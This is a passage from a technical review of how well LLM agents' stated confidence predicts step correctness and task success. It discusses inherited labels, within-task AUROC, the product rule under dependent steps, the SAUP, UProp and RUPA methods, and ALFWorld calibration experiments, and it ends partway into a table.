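The fitted function has the best ECE and AUROC on all three, but it improves calibration much more than ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE falls from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031, while the AUROC rises only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the improvement in ECE there seems to come from learning how often the agent succeeds. A transfer test supports this. When Zhang and colleagues trained the function on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, it ranked the runs as well as the directly trained function did,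 with an AUROC of 0.645, but its ECE was 0.504 because it had learned the wrong success rate. Calibration transferred better with a version trained on seven datasets. On GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that was not in its training data, its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a function trained on GAIA itself, although its AUROC was lower, at 0.647 against 0.686.

Across the eight benchmarks, the single most useful feature most often described the first or last step. This fits the strong results for confidence that agents state at the last step, but both findings come from finished runs.

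*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) predicts success with a probe on the model's internal activations, taken at the end of each action and averaged over the run. The paper tests the probe with three coding models on interactive Bash, SQL and Python tasks. Its AUROC was between 0.650 and 0.842, and it beat the fitted function from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type. In the exception, DeepSeek-Coder on Bash, the probe's Brier score was 0.167, only slightly better than the 0.174 from always guessing the success rate of 22.5 percent. A second method, which measures how far the activations move between steps, had a lower AUROC than the fitted function in four of the nine combinations.

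In this experiment each model attempted each task once, always choosing the most probable next token, so every comparison between a success and a failure compares two different tasks. The probe may have detected that a run was going badly, or only that the task was of a kind the model usually fails. The scores in Bouchard and Chauhan's test have the same ambiguity, because they all refer to a single main run per task and use the extra runs only to measure agreement.

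### Copying the outcome onto every step

Inherited labels, which give every step the run's final outcome, suit a forecast of task success. Given everything that has happened so far, the average label at a step is the probability that the run will succeed, so reporting that probability gives the best expected Brier score at every step. Reporting the probability that an action is correct may not, because a correct action in a failed run gets a 0 and a mistake that the agent repairs before succeeding gets a 1.

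When every step is labeled with the final outcome, long failures contribute more labels than short successes. In Hathidara's ALFWorld experiment, the untrained agent succeeded in 20.1 percent of its attempts, but only 5.7 percent of its steps belonged to successful attempts, so its failures must have been about four times as long as its successes on average. An agent that always gave a confidence of 0.20 would be right on average at the start of a task but far too confident over all its steps. To forecast well, an agent has to lower its confidence as an attempt continues, because not having finished yet is evidence of failure. Steps from one attempt also share a label, so 50 steps of one failure don't provide 50 independent tests.

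The labels can also reward a confidence score that contains no information about individual attempts. Suppose an agent tries two tasks four times each. It succeeds in three attempts at task A and one attempt at task B. It gives every step of task A a confidence of 0.8 and every step of task B 0.3.

| | Confidence at every step | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
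| Task B | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |

AUROC over the attempts compares the confidence of each of the four successes with that of each of the four failures. In nine of the 16 pairs, the success is on task A and the failure is on task B, so the success has the higher confidence. In one pair, the success is on task B and the failure is on task A, so the failure has the higher confidence. The other six pairs come from the same task and are ties, which count as half each. The AUROC is (9 + 3)/16 = 0.75, but within either task every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. The confidence separates the easier task from the harder one, but it doesn't predict which attempt at a task will fail or which step will go wrong.

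To separate these kinds of knowledge, Hathidara computes AUROC in four versions, all with inherited labels:

- **Pooled AUROC** compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one, whatever the task.
- **Between-task AUROC** first replaces each confidence with the average for its task, so only differences between tasks count.
- **Within-task AUROC** compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, then averages over the tasks that have both.
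- **Depth-matched within-task AUROC** also requires the two steps to have the same position in their attempts.

The last version is needed because successful attempts tend to be short. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds in three steps and another fails after ten, and in both the agent's confidence starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.05 per step. The two attempts have the same confidence at every position they share. Yet the within-task AUROC is 0.85, because the successful attempt has only early steps, where confidence is higher. Comparing only steps at the same position gives an AUROC of 0.5.

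The next table shows the results of these versions for a seven-billion-parameter agent on 128 ALFWorld tasks, before and after training with a Brier reward. The last column shows the results when each confidence in the untrained agent's attempts is replaced by minus the step number. A dash means that no value was reported for the step number.

| Version of AUROC | Steps compared | Untrained | Trained | Step number alone |
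|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | All | 0.740 | 0.799 | 0.817 |
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.761 | 0.499 |
| Pooled | First | 0.562 | 0.642 | 0.500 |
| Between-task | First three | 0.825 | 0.862 | – |
| Within-task | All | 0.651 | 0.673 | 0.750 |
| Within-task | First three | 0.606 | 0.585 | – |
| Depth-matched within-task | All | 0.633 | 0.659 | 0.500 |

The untrained agent's confidence has a pooled AUROC of 0.740, lower than the 0.817 from counting steps. The first three steps are a fairer test because step numbers carry almost no information there. Training improved the pooled score on those steps but not the within-task score, so the agent mainly got better at recognizing hard tasks early. Hathidara had chosen this within-task score as the main test in advance, and none of the four versions of the training reward passed it. Only 15 to 20 tasks per version had both a success and a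 failure, so the test could have missed a modest gain.

The untrained agent's confidence did carry some information about individual attempts, since its depth-matched score of 0.633 has a confidence interval of 0.565 to 0.715, which excludes chance. On TextWorld, another text game, training seemed to help the agent tell attempts apart in the first few steps. But the trained agent's within-task AUROC there was only 0.506, and a control agent rewarded for writing its confidence in the right format, whatever the number, reached 0.517. Hathidara doesn't credit the gain to the calibration reward.

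Attempts at the same task can differ in ways that predict success, despite the weak within-task scores. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) collected 50 attempts per task from each of three models and kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They converted every action and observation into a vector and, for each task, trained simple classifiers on about 33 labeled attempts. On the remaining attempts, the best classifier had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95, depending on the benchmark and the model. However, the classifiers had a large advantage over Hathidara's agent because they read complete attempts and had trained on labeled attempts at the same task.

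### Why the last step is so much better

To test whether an operator could be warned in time to stop a failing run, Li and colleagues cut each research run of at least 11 steps at several points and tried to predict the outcome from the part before the cut. Stated confidence reached a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the end of the run. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through, and all were below 0.70 at 90 percent. Combining five signals in one classifier did no better than stated confidence alone.

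The weak signal could be partly due to the question in the prompt. Li and colleagues mainly asked the agent for the probability that its current step would find useful information, which is a form of action confidence. A search can be very likely to find something useful in a run that will still fail, so a low AUROC against the outcome doesn't show that the agent judged its searches badly. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked whether the current path would lead to the correct final answer. With one model on two benchmarks, the signal was again weak until near the end of the run, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

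They attribute the weak early signal to path switching, when an agent abandons one line of search for another. For example, one agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador searched for ambassadors, then for Nobel laureates' schools, and found the man only when it combined the two clues. Its early confidences of 70 and 65 percent referred to searches it soon gave up. On BrowseComp, 86.8 percent of runs contained at least one switch. On tasks of every difficulty, confidence predicted the outcome much better five steps after the last switch than one step before it. For medium tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.539 to 0.821. But the later step is also closer to the end of the run, so some of the improvement may come from being nearly finished rather than from settling on a path.

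Results on coding tasks offer some support for the explanation. Changes to files persist in these tasks, which makes it harder to start over. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, half of the runs contained a switch, and the halfway AUROC for three models was between 0.655 and 0.781. The same models scored between 0.583 and 0.594 on the research questions.

The research agents were badly overconfident, even at the end of their runs. Their mean confidence was 77 percent halfway through and 65 percent at the end, but 31 percent of the runs succeeded. The ECE was 0.463 at the halfway point and 0.342 at the end. Both figures equal the signed gap between mean confidence and success rate, so the agents were not underconfident in any bin. Because the AUROC was high at the end, an operator can use the final confidence to decide which answers to distrust, but not as a probability of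 success.

For research questions, this late signal can still be useful. If the operator flags every run with a final confidence below 80 percent, 95 percent of the flagged runs are failures, but they include only 46 percent of all failures. If the operator applies the same rule halfway through, 68 percent of the flagged runs fail, compared with 62 percent of all runs. In a test with two models, restarting runs that ended with low confidence gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps than the method in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, which makes the agent reconsider during the run. Restarting takes only computing time if the agent has been reading web pages, but it cannot undo a nonrefundable payment.

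### What the outcome can't locate

Scoring confidence against the outcome still has advantages. A traveler cares whether the right flight is booked, and a program can often check that without anyone judging the individual steps. Agents trained by reinforcement learning already attempt each task several times, so the labels require no extra work. The evaluator also doesn't have to choose a rule for what makes a step correct.

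Outcome labels still contain errors. In Bouchard and Chauhan's test, some retail labels depend on how a language model interprets the final message, and a failure caused by the simulated customer counts against the agent. The judge in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* agreed with human experts on 90 to 95 percent of the runs they checked. Such errors limit the score even a perfect forecaster could get.

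Better labels still would not show which step was at fault, because every step in a run has the same inherited label. Shuffling the confidences within a run therefore leaves the Brier score, ECE and pooled AUROC unchanged. Suppose the booking agent had swapped two of its confidences, giving 0.6 to the account lookup and 0.9 to the payment that left out the bag. Its Brier score against inherited labels would still be 0.655. Against the step labels, its Brier score would worsen from 0.105 to 0.255 and its AUROC would fall from 1 to 0.17, because it would now be most confident in its mistake.

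Shuffling doesn't change the mean or the minimum either. It does change the last confidence, but that measure leaves out all the earlier steps. Depth-matched AUROC depends on the order because it compares the fourth step of one attempt with the fourth step of another. But its labels are still based only on how each attempt ended. If the fourth step of a failed booking was a correct search and the mistake came at the ninth, low confidence at the fourth step would still improve the score.

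## If each step's confidence is right, is the task's confidence right?

The product rule estimates the chance that an agent will complete a task by multiplying its confidences in the individual steps. The booking agent's four confidences, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, give a 0.39 chance that the whole booking will succeed. The rule needs no outcome labels or extra model calls, but Lin and colleagues show that it can be wrong even when the agent's confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated.

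### Calibration for steps and for tasks

Write cₜ for the confidence in the action at step t, Yₜ for that step's label, fₜ for a task forecast made after step t, and Y for the task outcome. Lin and colleagues use two definitions:

- **Step-level calibration:** Pr(Yₜ = 1 | cₜ = p) = p for every value p that the agent reports.
- **Trajectory-level calibration:** Pr(Y = 1 | fₜ = r) = r for every value r that the agent reports, at each step t separately.

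Confidence at each step can be right in two senses. The first is ordinary calibration, checked against step labels. The second is calibration as a forecast of the task's outcome, meaning that after any given step, 80 percent of the runs with a forecast of 0.8 go on to succeed.

Checking each step separately prevents errors from cancelling. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 0.5 chance of success. Among the runs that reach some early step, 70 percent succeed, and among an equal number of forecasts from later steps, 30 percent belong to successful runs. An evaluator who pools the two groups finds a success rate of 50 percent and concludes that the agent is calibrated, although it is wrong by 0.2 in each group. The set of runs also changes from step to step, because only runs that last at least ten steps have a forecast at step ten.

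### Two steps and one coin

Lin and colleagues prove their point with a two-step task that succeeds only if both steps are correct. A fair coin flip determines which steps the agent gets right. In one version, both steps are correct on heads and both are wrong on tails. In the other, only the first step is correct on heads and only the second on tails. In both versions, each step is correct half the time, so an agent that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at each step. The last row of the table adds a version where each step has its own coin.

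| What decides the steps | Confidence at each step | Product | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct on heads | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| First correct on heads, second on tails | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A separate coin for each step | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent reports the same numbers in all three rows, so no formula that uses only those numbers, such as their average or minimum, can give the right success rate in every row.

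Both kinds of link can occur. If the booking agent misreads the travel date, its search and payment will both be wrong. An agent with time for only one careful check might get either the fare rules or the bag right, but rarely both.

For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are correct is

Pr(both correct) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two step labels. It is positive when the steps tend to succeed or fail together, zero when they are unrelated, and negative when success at one tends to come with failure at the other. In the first row of the table ρ is 1, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In the second row ρ is −1, which gives 0. For steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the product is 0.72 but the true chance is 0.78. With more than two steps, Lin and colleagues point out, even the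 correlations between all pairs of steps don't determine the answer.

The survival convention counts a step as correct only if the task can still succeed. This rules out the second row, because a first step that guarantees the second will fail would be scored 0. The first row is still possible, although Lin and colleagues conclude that the convention removes the problem. In that row, the steps' confidences of 0.5 are calibrated but multiply to 0.25, while half the tasks succeed.

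### The exact rule

When a task succeeds only if every step is correct, its chance of success R is always

R = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_T

where qₜ is the probability that step t is correct given that all the earlier steps were. The product rule uses pₜ instead, the probability that step t is correct over all runs, including those that had already gone wrong. The two probabilities are equal if the steps are independent. In the first row of the coin example, q₂ is 1 because a correct first step guarantees a correct second one, and the exact rule gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

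Small chances of error add up over a long task. If each of 20 independent steps is correct 95 percent of the time, about 60 percent of runs are still free of errors after ten steps, and about 36 percent (0.95²⁰) are after all 20. The average run contains one wrong step.

When an agent gets each of 20 steps right 95 percent of the time, its task success rate depends on how the errors are spread across runs. If errors are independent, about 36 percent of tasks succeed. If the same 5 percent of runs get every step wrong, 95 percent succeed. If every run contains exactly one wrong step at a random position, none succeed. A confidence of 0.95 at every step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases.

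An evaluator could avoid the problem by estimating qₜ instead of pₜ, but only runs without an earlier mistake provide evidence about qₜ. In the independent case, 1,000 runs leave about 377 for estimating q₂₀. The agent also may not know that an earlier step went wrong, so the confidence it states at step 20 may reflect a mixture of runs with and without a hidden error.

### How far off the product can be

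Lin and colleagues also limit how much the links between steps can distort the product of the step accuracies:

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|

In the first row of the coin example, the right side is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5 and the actual error is 0.25. The size of each term depends on how strongly the step is linked to the ones before it:

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ · √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) · √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁)

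Here Rₖ₋₁ is the chance that the first k − 1 steps are all correct, and ρₖ is the correlation between step k being correct and all the earlier steps being correct. The last factor grows as Rₖ₋₁ falls, so the same correlation produces a larger gap late in a run.

Lin and colleagues calculate the bound for 20 steps that are each correct 90 percent of the time. The coefficient of ρₖ rises from 0.10 at the second step to 0.76 at the twentieth, and the coefficients sum to 7.97. If the correlation is about 0.13 at every step, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

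The bound becomes so loose because it adds up every gap at full size. In the exact expression for the error, each gap is multiplied by the chance that all earlier steps are correct and by the accuracies of the later steps. These multipliers shrink when a run has many steps, so the actual error can be modest even when the bound is too loose to be useful. An evaluator with enough labeled runs to calculate the bound can instead compare the product directly with the observed success rate.

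### Two faults in opposite directions

So far the product has been of step accuracies. An agent multiplies its reported confidences, which adds a second source of error. Lin and colleagues separate the two:

c₁c₂…c_T − R = (c₁c₂…c_T − p₁p₂…p_T) − (R − p₁p₂…p_T)

The first bracket is the difference between the agent's reported confidence and the accuracy of its steps. If the agent is overconfident at every step, this bracket is positive and makes the product of the confidences too high. The second bracket is the effect of dependence between steps. If steps tend to succeed or fail together, R is higher than the product of the accuracies, so the dependence makes the product of the confidences too low.

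Overconfidence at each step and dependence between steps can cancel out when the step confidences are multiplied. Suppose a task has four steps, each correct 90 percent of the time, and dependence between the steps raises the task's success rate from 0.66 to 0.72. If an agent reports 0.92 at each step, the product is also 0.72, even though the agent is overconfident and its steps are not independent. A product far above the success rate is easier to interpret when steps tend to succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues note that this kind of dependence cannot be the cause, so the evaluator should look at the confidences.

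The first bracket can differ from zero even when an agent is calibrated on each step, because the agent can report different confidence on different tasks. Suppose half of an agent's two-step tasks are easy, with each step correct 90 percent of the time, and half are hard, with each step correct 50 percent of the time. Suppose also that the steps are independent within each kind of task. Then 70 percent of steps are correct and 53 percent of tasks succeed.

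| What the agent reports | Step-level calibration | Product on easy tasks | Product on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 at every step | Perfect | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 on easy tasks, 0.5 on hard tasks | Perfect | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| True success rate | – | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Across all tasks, the steps are linked because a correct first step suggests an easy task. An agent that recognizes a task's difficulty has already accounted for this link, so multiplying its step confidences gives the right task confidence. Step-level calibration doesn't distinguish this agent from one that can't recognize difficulty. Whether the product rule works therefore depends partly on how much the agent knows about the task.

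### Four questions in a chain

To measure the two faults, Lin and colleagues built tasks from four unrelated questions and counted a task as a success only if all four answers were right. The questions came from GSM8K (school math problems) or TriviaQA (trivia). Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, answered them either in one shared conversation or in four separate ones, with 150 chains in each condition. This design gives every step an exact label. The table compares the ECE of the individual answers with the ECE of the product of the four confidences, and adds what the step accuracy alone would predict.

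| Condition | Step accuracy | Step ECE | Accuracy to the fourth power | Chains with all four right | ECE of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared | 0.782 | 0.175 | 0.374 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| GSM8K, separate | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.393 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| TriviaQA, shared | 0.740 | 0.159 | 0.300 | 0.293 | 0.361 |
| TriviaQA, separate | 0.730 | 0.203 | 0.284 | 0.287 | 0.466 |

Confidence errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per step became errors of 0.36 to 0.53 per task, 2.3 to 2.9 times as large. Multiplying the step probabilities was mostly sound, since in three of the four conditions step accuracy to the fourth power was within about 0.01 of the share of chains that succeeded. But the model's reported step confidence was too high, averaging between 0.90 and 0.98. The products predicted that 65 to 91 percent of chains would succeed, but only 29 to 42 percent did.

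Lin and colleagues calculated both faults in the shared GSM8K condition, where the steps showed some sign of a link. The average product of the step confidences was 0.840, the product of the accuracies at each of the four positions was 0.372, and the chains' success rate was 0.420. Overconfidence therefore added 0.468 to the product, and the link between the steps offset 0.048 of that, which is within the bound of 0.095.

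A moderate error in step confidence can quickly become a large error in task confidence. An average product of 0.840 over four steps corresponds to a confidence of about 0.957 per step, compared with a step accuracy of 0.782. If these rates stayed the same and the steps were independent, the gap between predicted and true success would be 0.56 at eight steps. At 20 steps it would shrink to 0.41, but only because true success would be below 0.01 while the product would still be 0.42.

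Lin and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to predict a chain's success from five features: the mean, minimum, maximum and product of its step confidences, and the number of steps. It lowered the task ECE to between 0.039 and 0.175, although none of these features describes links between steps. This supports the view that overconfidence was the main fault, but the regression has to be fitted to chains whose outcomes are known, and a low ECE doesn't show that it can distinguish chains that will fail from those that will succeed.

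The roughly ten-to-one split between the faults may not apply to ordinary agents. The questions were unrelated, so only the shared conversation could link the steps. The average correlation between pairs of step errors was 0.089 in the shared GSM8K condition, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.159, and close to zero in the other three conditions. Lin and colleagues treat the one positive result as a hypothesis because they ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. In ALFWorld, where each action depends on what the agent has already done, they found stronger links between steps and a larger gap between the product of the step accuracies and the actual task success rate.

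### When a wrong step doesn't end the task

All these formulas assume that a task succeeds exactly when every step is correct. Lin and colleagues call this the absorbing-failure convention, because under it a run that goes wrong can never recover. The assumption is false when an agent repairs a mistake, or when every step is correct but the task fails for outside reasons.

Write C for the chance that every step is correct, a for the chance that such a run fails anyway, and b for the chance that a run with at least one wrong step still succeeds. Then

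Pr(success) = C(1 − a) + (1 − C)b

The convention sets both a and b to zero. For the 20 independent steps above, C is 0.36. If the agent recovers from half of the runs that contain a mistake, its success rate is 0.68, nearly double C. If it never recovers, and one in ten runs without a mistake fails for outside reasons, its success rate is 0.32.

Without the convention, the exact rule and the bound still describe C, but C is no longer the chance of success. Under the convention, a task can't succeed more often than its least reliable step. If the agent can recover from mistakes, it can get one step right only 60 percent of the time and still finish 80 percent of its tasks. The definition of trajectory-level calibration doesn't change, because it compares a forecast with the observed outcome and uses no step labels.

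A running product of step confidences has a related weakness as a forecast during a task. It covers only the steps taken so far, and it can never rise. A good forecast should rise when a difficult search finds the right flight or the agent repairs a mistake.

### Methods that link the steps

Several methods replace the simple product with a calculation that lets earlier steps affect the uncertainty of later ones. Oh and colleagues give the arithmetic behind many of them. If uncertainty is measured as entropy, the uncertainty of a whole run is exactly the sum of the uncertainty of each action and observation, given what came before. This is the chain rule again, with logarithms turning products into sums. However, the total measures how much the run could vary, not how likely it is to fail. For example, an agent choosing between two equally good flights has high entropy but no extra risk of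 failure.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to the uncertainty of steps where the agent seems to be off course. A step's uncertainty Uᵢ comes from the average token probability of the agent's reasoning and action. Its weight Wᵢ depends on two distances, which a small language model estimates: how far the run has moved from the question, and how poorly the latest observation fits the action. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a sequence of measurements, uses the distances to judge whether the run is on course, somewhat off course or far off course. The uncertainty of the run is

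U = √((1/N) · Σᵢ (Wᵢ Uᵢ)²)

where N is the number of steps. Zhao and colleagues scored U by AUROC against whether the final answer was correct. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, an agent built on Llama 3 8B reached 0.787, compared with 0.584 for the same formula without weights. The benefit was smaller elsewhere, and with GPT-4o on HotpotQA the unweighted formula did slightly better, at 0.782 against 0.778.

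Training the hidden Markov model requires people to label the state of the run at each step, so SAUP uses step-level judgments to predict an outcome. Those labels seem to add little. The version that uses the raw distances as weights needs no labels, and it scored 0.755 on StrategyQA with Llama 3 8B. With the 70B model it scored 0.809, compared with 0.783 for the trained version.

In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) split the uncertainty at each step into two parts. The intrinsic part is how unsure the agent is about its next decision, given the decisions it has already made. The extrinsic part is how much that decision depends on earlier ones that could have gone differently, which they define as mutual information. To estimate both, they run the task to the end several times, sampling several possible decisions at each step and following one of them. An earlier step adds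 more extrinsic uncertainty the more its sampled alternatives differ from the decision the agent followed.

Duan and colleagues prove that, with enough samples and under a smoothness assumption, UProp's estimate approaches the total entropy of the agent's decisions. UProp measures how the agent's decisions at different steps depend on each other, whereas the product rule fails because of dependence between whether the steps are correct. On tasks that included operating a computer and answering questions with Wikipedia, UProp improved AUROC by 2.3 to 11 percent over methods designed for single answers. It requires running the whole task repeatedly, so an operator couldn't use it on a live booking that takes payment.

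Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, argue that a step may depend on a much earlier one and have little to do with the step just before it. Their method, RUPA, turns a run into a graph that links steps to the original goal and to the earlier steps they repeat, extend or respond to. It counts failed tool calls, empty results and conflicting feedback as uncertainty, along with the entropy of the agent's own text. At each step, RUPA takes a weighted average of the uncertainty in the connected steps, with less weight on older ones, and adds it to the step's own uncertainty.

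Ma and colleagues scored all the methods against whether the whole task failed, using customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three benchmarks for three of their six models. Tracer is another method that uses the history of the run.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.559 | 0.579 | 0.711 |
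| Sequence probability | 0.566 | 0.596 | 0.712 |
| UProp | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.721 |
| SAUP | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.761 |
| Tracer | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.743 |
| RUPA | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.780 |

RUPA ranks first with every model, but the choice of model matters more than the method, since plain entropy on Gemma beats RUPA on either Qwen model. SAUP does much worse here than on question answering. With Qwen3.5-27B on Terminal-Bench 2, its AUROC was 0.491, slightly below chance.

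Ma and colleagues report that the riskiest step in a failed run can occur anywhere in the run and usually repeats earlier behavior. But they found these steps with an automatic risk score, so the pattern may partly reflect how the score measures risk.

SAUP, UProp and RUPA output uncertainty scores, which must be converted before they can be read as probabilities of success. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le that produces a probability directly. It treats a run as a series of moves between a few states, such as on track and off track, until the run ends in success or failure. Suppose that at each step an agent on track finishes the task with probability 0.2, goes off track with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays on track. An agent off track returns with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays off track. Solving the two resulting equations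 gives a 0.83 chance of success when the agent is on track and 0.5 when it is off track. If the agent could never get back on track, the chances would be 0.67 and 0. The method accounts for repaired mistakes, but its answer depends on how well the chosen states describe the agent. If "off track" includes both a wrong search and a nonrefundable payment for the wrong flight, a single probability of recovery will be wrong for both.

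## Do the two scores agree on the same trajectories?

To compare the two scores, an evaluator needs an agent that reports its confidence in both its current action and the final outcome at every step, in an environment that labels both the steps and the outcome. Lin and colleagues built such a test in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agents' confidence in their actions was too low when scored against the step labels, but their forecasts of the outcome were far too high late in a run.

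### The ALFWorld experiment

An ALFWorld agent moves through a simulated home, opening cupboards and carrying objects, until it finishes a chore or reaches its step limit, here 50. The game includes a hand-written expert planner that can work out the remaining plan from any state. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen that plan, which is the lenient version of the distance rule.

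The agents ran on two small open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs over 134 games, about 3.8 per game, with some randomness in its choices so that runs of the same game differed. The researchers also scheduled 512 runs for Llama-3.1-8B, in 16 batches of 32, but discarded three batches in which a call to the planner took more than two minutes. The remaining 416 runs still covered every game, although discarding batches this way may have favored states that the planner handles quickly.

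The table gives the signed gap for the first ten and the last ten of the 50 steps, with positive values meaning overconfidence. The gaps for action confidence use the step labels, and those for forecasts use the outcomes of the runs still going at each step.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 51.4% | 31.7% |
| Mean number of steps | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| Action confidence, steps 1–10 | −0.225 | −0.107 |
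| Action confidence, steps 41–50 | −0.311 | −0.133 |
| Task forecast, steps 1–10 | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Task forecast, steps 41–50 | +0.420 | +0.832 |

Both models' action confidence was too low throughout the 50 steps. Qwen's forecasts started too low and ended too high, and Llama's were too high from the start. In all of Lin and colleagues' tests, on ALFWorld and on HotpotQA, late forecasts were too high, but early forecasts were too high or too low depending on the model.

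Part of the late error arises because most runs still going after 40 steps will fail. About 68 percent of Qwen's runs reached step 20, and about 49 percent of all its runs failed. If the failed runs used all 50 steps, at most 28 percent of the runs that reached step 20 went on to succeed. A calibrated forecast of success would therefore have fallen to about half its starting value by step 20.

Both models grew more confident as their chances of success got worse, Llama much more than Qwen. Given Qwen's success rate and the early gap, its forecasts can't have averaged much more than 0.40 over the first ten steps. Over the last ten they averaged at least 0.42, because they exceeded the success rate by 0.42 and that rate can't be negative. By the same arithmetic, Llama's forecasts averaged at most about 0.62 early and at least 0.83 late.

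Lin and colleagues compare the opposite errors to a finding in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), where search tools made agents more overconfident and code interpreters made them less so. The parallel is loose because that study compared different kinds of tool, while the ALFWorld test compares two numbers an agent stated at the same step.

The published figures are enough to roughly compare the same confidences with both kinds of label. About 96 percent of Llama's steps pass the lenient step label, and its action confidences are about 0.12 too low against those labels, so they must have averaged about 0.84. Only 11 percent of its steps belonged to successful runs, so the same confidences would be about 0.73 too high if each step inherited its run's outcome as its label. The two kinds of label disagree on at least 85 percent of the steps.

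### How much of the underconfidence comes from the label?

When 96 percent of steps pass, any agent whose action confidence averages less than 0.96 looks underconfident. Qwen's averaged roughly 0.74 early in a run and 0.65 late. If only 65 percent of the late steps had been labeled as passing, the late gap between average confidence and the pass rate would have been zero.

A stricter label, which counts a step only if it shortens the plan, could reverse the sign. Suppose the planner could finish a chore in 15 steps and the agent fails after 50. Unless the agent also lengthens the plan, at most 15 of its 50 steps, or 30 percent, can count, and a confidence of 0.65 would be too high by at least 0.35.

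The agent may also have interpreted the question more strictly than the criterion used to label its steps. An agent that opens a third cupboard in search of a mug might give the action a confidence of 0.6, which is reasonable if it thinks the question is whether the mug is in that cupboard. The lenient label marks the step correct even if the cupboard is empty. Qwen's gap widened by 0.086 between the early and late steps, and Llama's by 0.026. Under the lenient label, this counts as worsening calibration, but lower confidence seems appropriate for an agent that has searched for 40 steps without success.

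Results for a stronger model also suggest that the label matters. When Zeng and colleagues scored GPT-5.4's stated action confidence against Mind2Web's much stricter reference actions, only 19.4 percent of steps were correct and the ECE was 0.500. Underconfidence could contribute at most 0.194 to the ECE, so most of the error must have come from overconfidence.

Even under the lenient label, "underconfident" describes the average step, not the mistakes. In the 201 Qwen runs that contained a wrong step, the agent's mean confidence in its first wrong action was 0.856. Its average over the first ten steps was at most 0.775, so Qwen was more confident in its first mistake than in a typical action. Llama's confidence at its first mistake was 0.844, close to its average. Correcting the underconfidence by raising all the confidences would make these mistakes look even safer.

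### Links between steps, and the product rule on long runs

In the test with chains of unrelated questions, one wrong answer barely helped predict the next. ALFWorld steps depend on each other, since an agent that carries the wrong object will also put the wrong object in the sink. Lin and colleagues measured this dependence with ρₖ, the correlation between a step and all those before it. They compared only runs of the same game, so that differences in difficulty between games could not produce the correlation.

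The size of the link depends heavily on what counts as a correct step. The researchers tried two other labels, which follow the outcome more closely than the lenient one. The first accepts any admissible action, meaning one the game allows in the current state. The second is strict and accepts only steps that make progress. The brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| Step label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
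|---|---|---|
| Plan does not get longer | 0.035 [0.002, 0.067] | 0.021 [−0.006, 0.047] |
| Action is admissible | 0.178 [0.123, 0.236] | 0.267 [0.202, 0.329] |
| Plan gets shorter | 0.395 [0.304, 0.478] | 0.265 [0.119, 0.404] |

The link is barely detectable under the lenient label. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the label's 0.96 pass rate, which leaves too few wrong steps to correlate with anything, and they recommend that evaluators report results under every available label. Pooling all of Qwen's games gave a correlation of 0.079 under the lenient label, more than twice the value within games. Much of the pooled figure therefore reflects differences in difficulty between games, which is why it also matters to compare runs of the same game.

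Even these weak links affect the product rule on long runs. The next table compares the product of Qwen's step accuracies with the share of runs that had made no wrong step, using the lenient label. It also gives the theoretical bound on the difference.

| Steps | Product of step accuracies | Runs with no wrong step | Difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
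| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |

The product is too low at both lengths, as expected when wrong steps cluster in the same runs. At 50 steps the true share is almost twice the product. The bound holds but gives very little information at that length. About 61 percent of all Qwen's runs contained no wrong step, so the 0.274 presumably covers only runs that lasted 50 steps.

Neither column gives the probability that the agent finishes the task, because an agent in ALFWorld can recover from a wrong step and can also fail without making one.

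### What followed the first wrong step

Comparing the step labels with the outcomes shows both kinds of run. These counts are derived from the published rates, using the lenient label to determine what is wrong.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
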